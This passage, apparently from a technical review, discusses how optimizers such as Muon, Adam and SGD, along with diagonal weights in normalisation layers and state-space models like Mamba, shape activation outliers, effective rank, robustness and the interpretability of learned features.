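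Unlike Adam, Muon treats all rotations of a weight matrix alike, so it should produce smaller outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found that Muon did have the lowest ratio of largest to median activation among six optimizers. But small outliers didn't guarantee robustness to rounding. In models with 1.5 billion parameters and the same loss, average benchmark accuracy after simple 4-bit rounding was 48% with Muon and 63% with AdamW. Robustness also depends on how errors build up from layer to layer, which a measure of outliers in one layer doesn't capture.

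Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, looked at the features more directly. Models trained with Muon handled typing errors better than those trained with Adam, generally did better on corrupted images, and adapted better to new tasks. Their activations were also spread over more directions, as measured by effective rank, which equals 2 if the activations use two directions equally and about 1.4 if the split is 90% to 10%. Averaged over the layers of a small GPT-2 model, effective rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

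These experiments don't test whether the features are readable. More directions could mean that features are less crowded, or that there are more features to explain. Outliers could also account for part of the difference, because one coordinate that is large on every token makes up much of the total and lowers the effective rank.

Muon can also change which features a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with an extra bright pixel whose position revealed the correct label. SGD learned the shape of the digit first and relied on the pixel only later. Muon learned both at once and ended up relying more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, however, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

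In another task, a network had to translate four symbols between seven input formats and seven output formats, but it saw only 14 of the 49 format combinations during training. With SGD, it learned one shared mapping of rank 4 and handled the unseen combinations correctly. With a simplified version of Muon, it memorised the training combinations separately and failed on the rest. The shared mapping is likely to be easier to explain because one mechanism covers every case, but this is an inference from the rank and the errors, since Dragutinović and colleagues didn't trace circuits.

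### Diagonal weights

The most common diagonal weights in a transformer are the scales in its normalisation layers, which give each residual coordinate its own trained parameter. Kaul and colleagues tested the effect of these scales in models with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam. Kurtosis was 3.0 with one shared scale and 381 with a separate scale for each coordinate.

A diagonal weight matrix can therefore produce special axes even when the optimizer scales the gradients in rotated coordinates. Special axes can also appear without such a matrix, since He and colleagues still found large outliers under AdamW after removing the scales. The outliers in both cases are not evidence that the coordinates are readable.

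Diagonal state-space models such as Mamba rely more heavily on diagonal weights. They process text with a running state instead of attention, and each coordinate of the state has its own decay factor. In the simplest version, a coordinate's new value is its old value times the decay factor, plus an input. After ten tokens, about 0.1% of an input remains if the factor is 0.5, and about 35% remains if it is 0.9.

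This form limits how the state's coordinates can mix. Suppose we replace two coordinates, with decay factors 0.5 and 0.9, with their sum s and difference d. Before any input is added, the next sum is 0.7s − 0.2d, which depends on both s and d, so the update is no longer diagonal. If the decay factors differ, keeping the update diagonal fixes each coordinate up to scale, as in a diagonal linear network. In Mamba the factors also change with the input, but the update stays diagonal.

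Each coordinate then retains information over a definite timescale. What it retains depends on the dense matrices that supply its input, so it can still be polysemantic. The diagonal form makes individual coordinates reasonable units to examine, but only labelling and ablating them in trained models can show whether they are interpretable.
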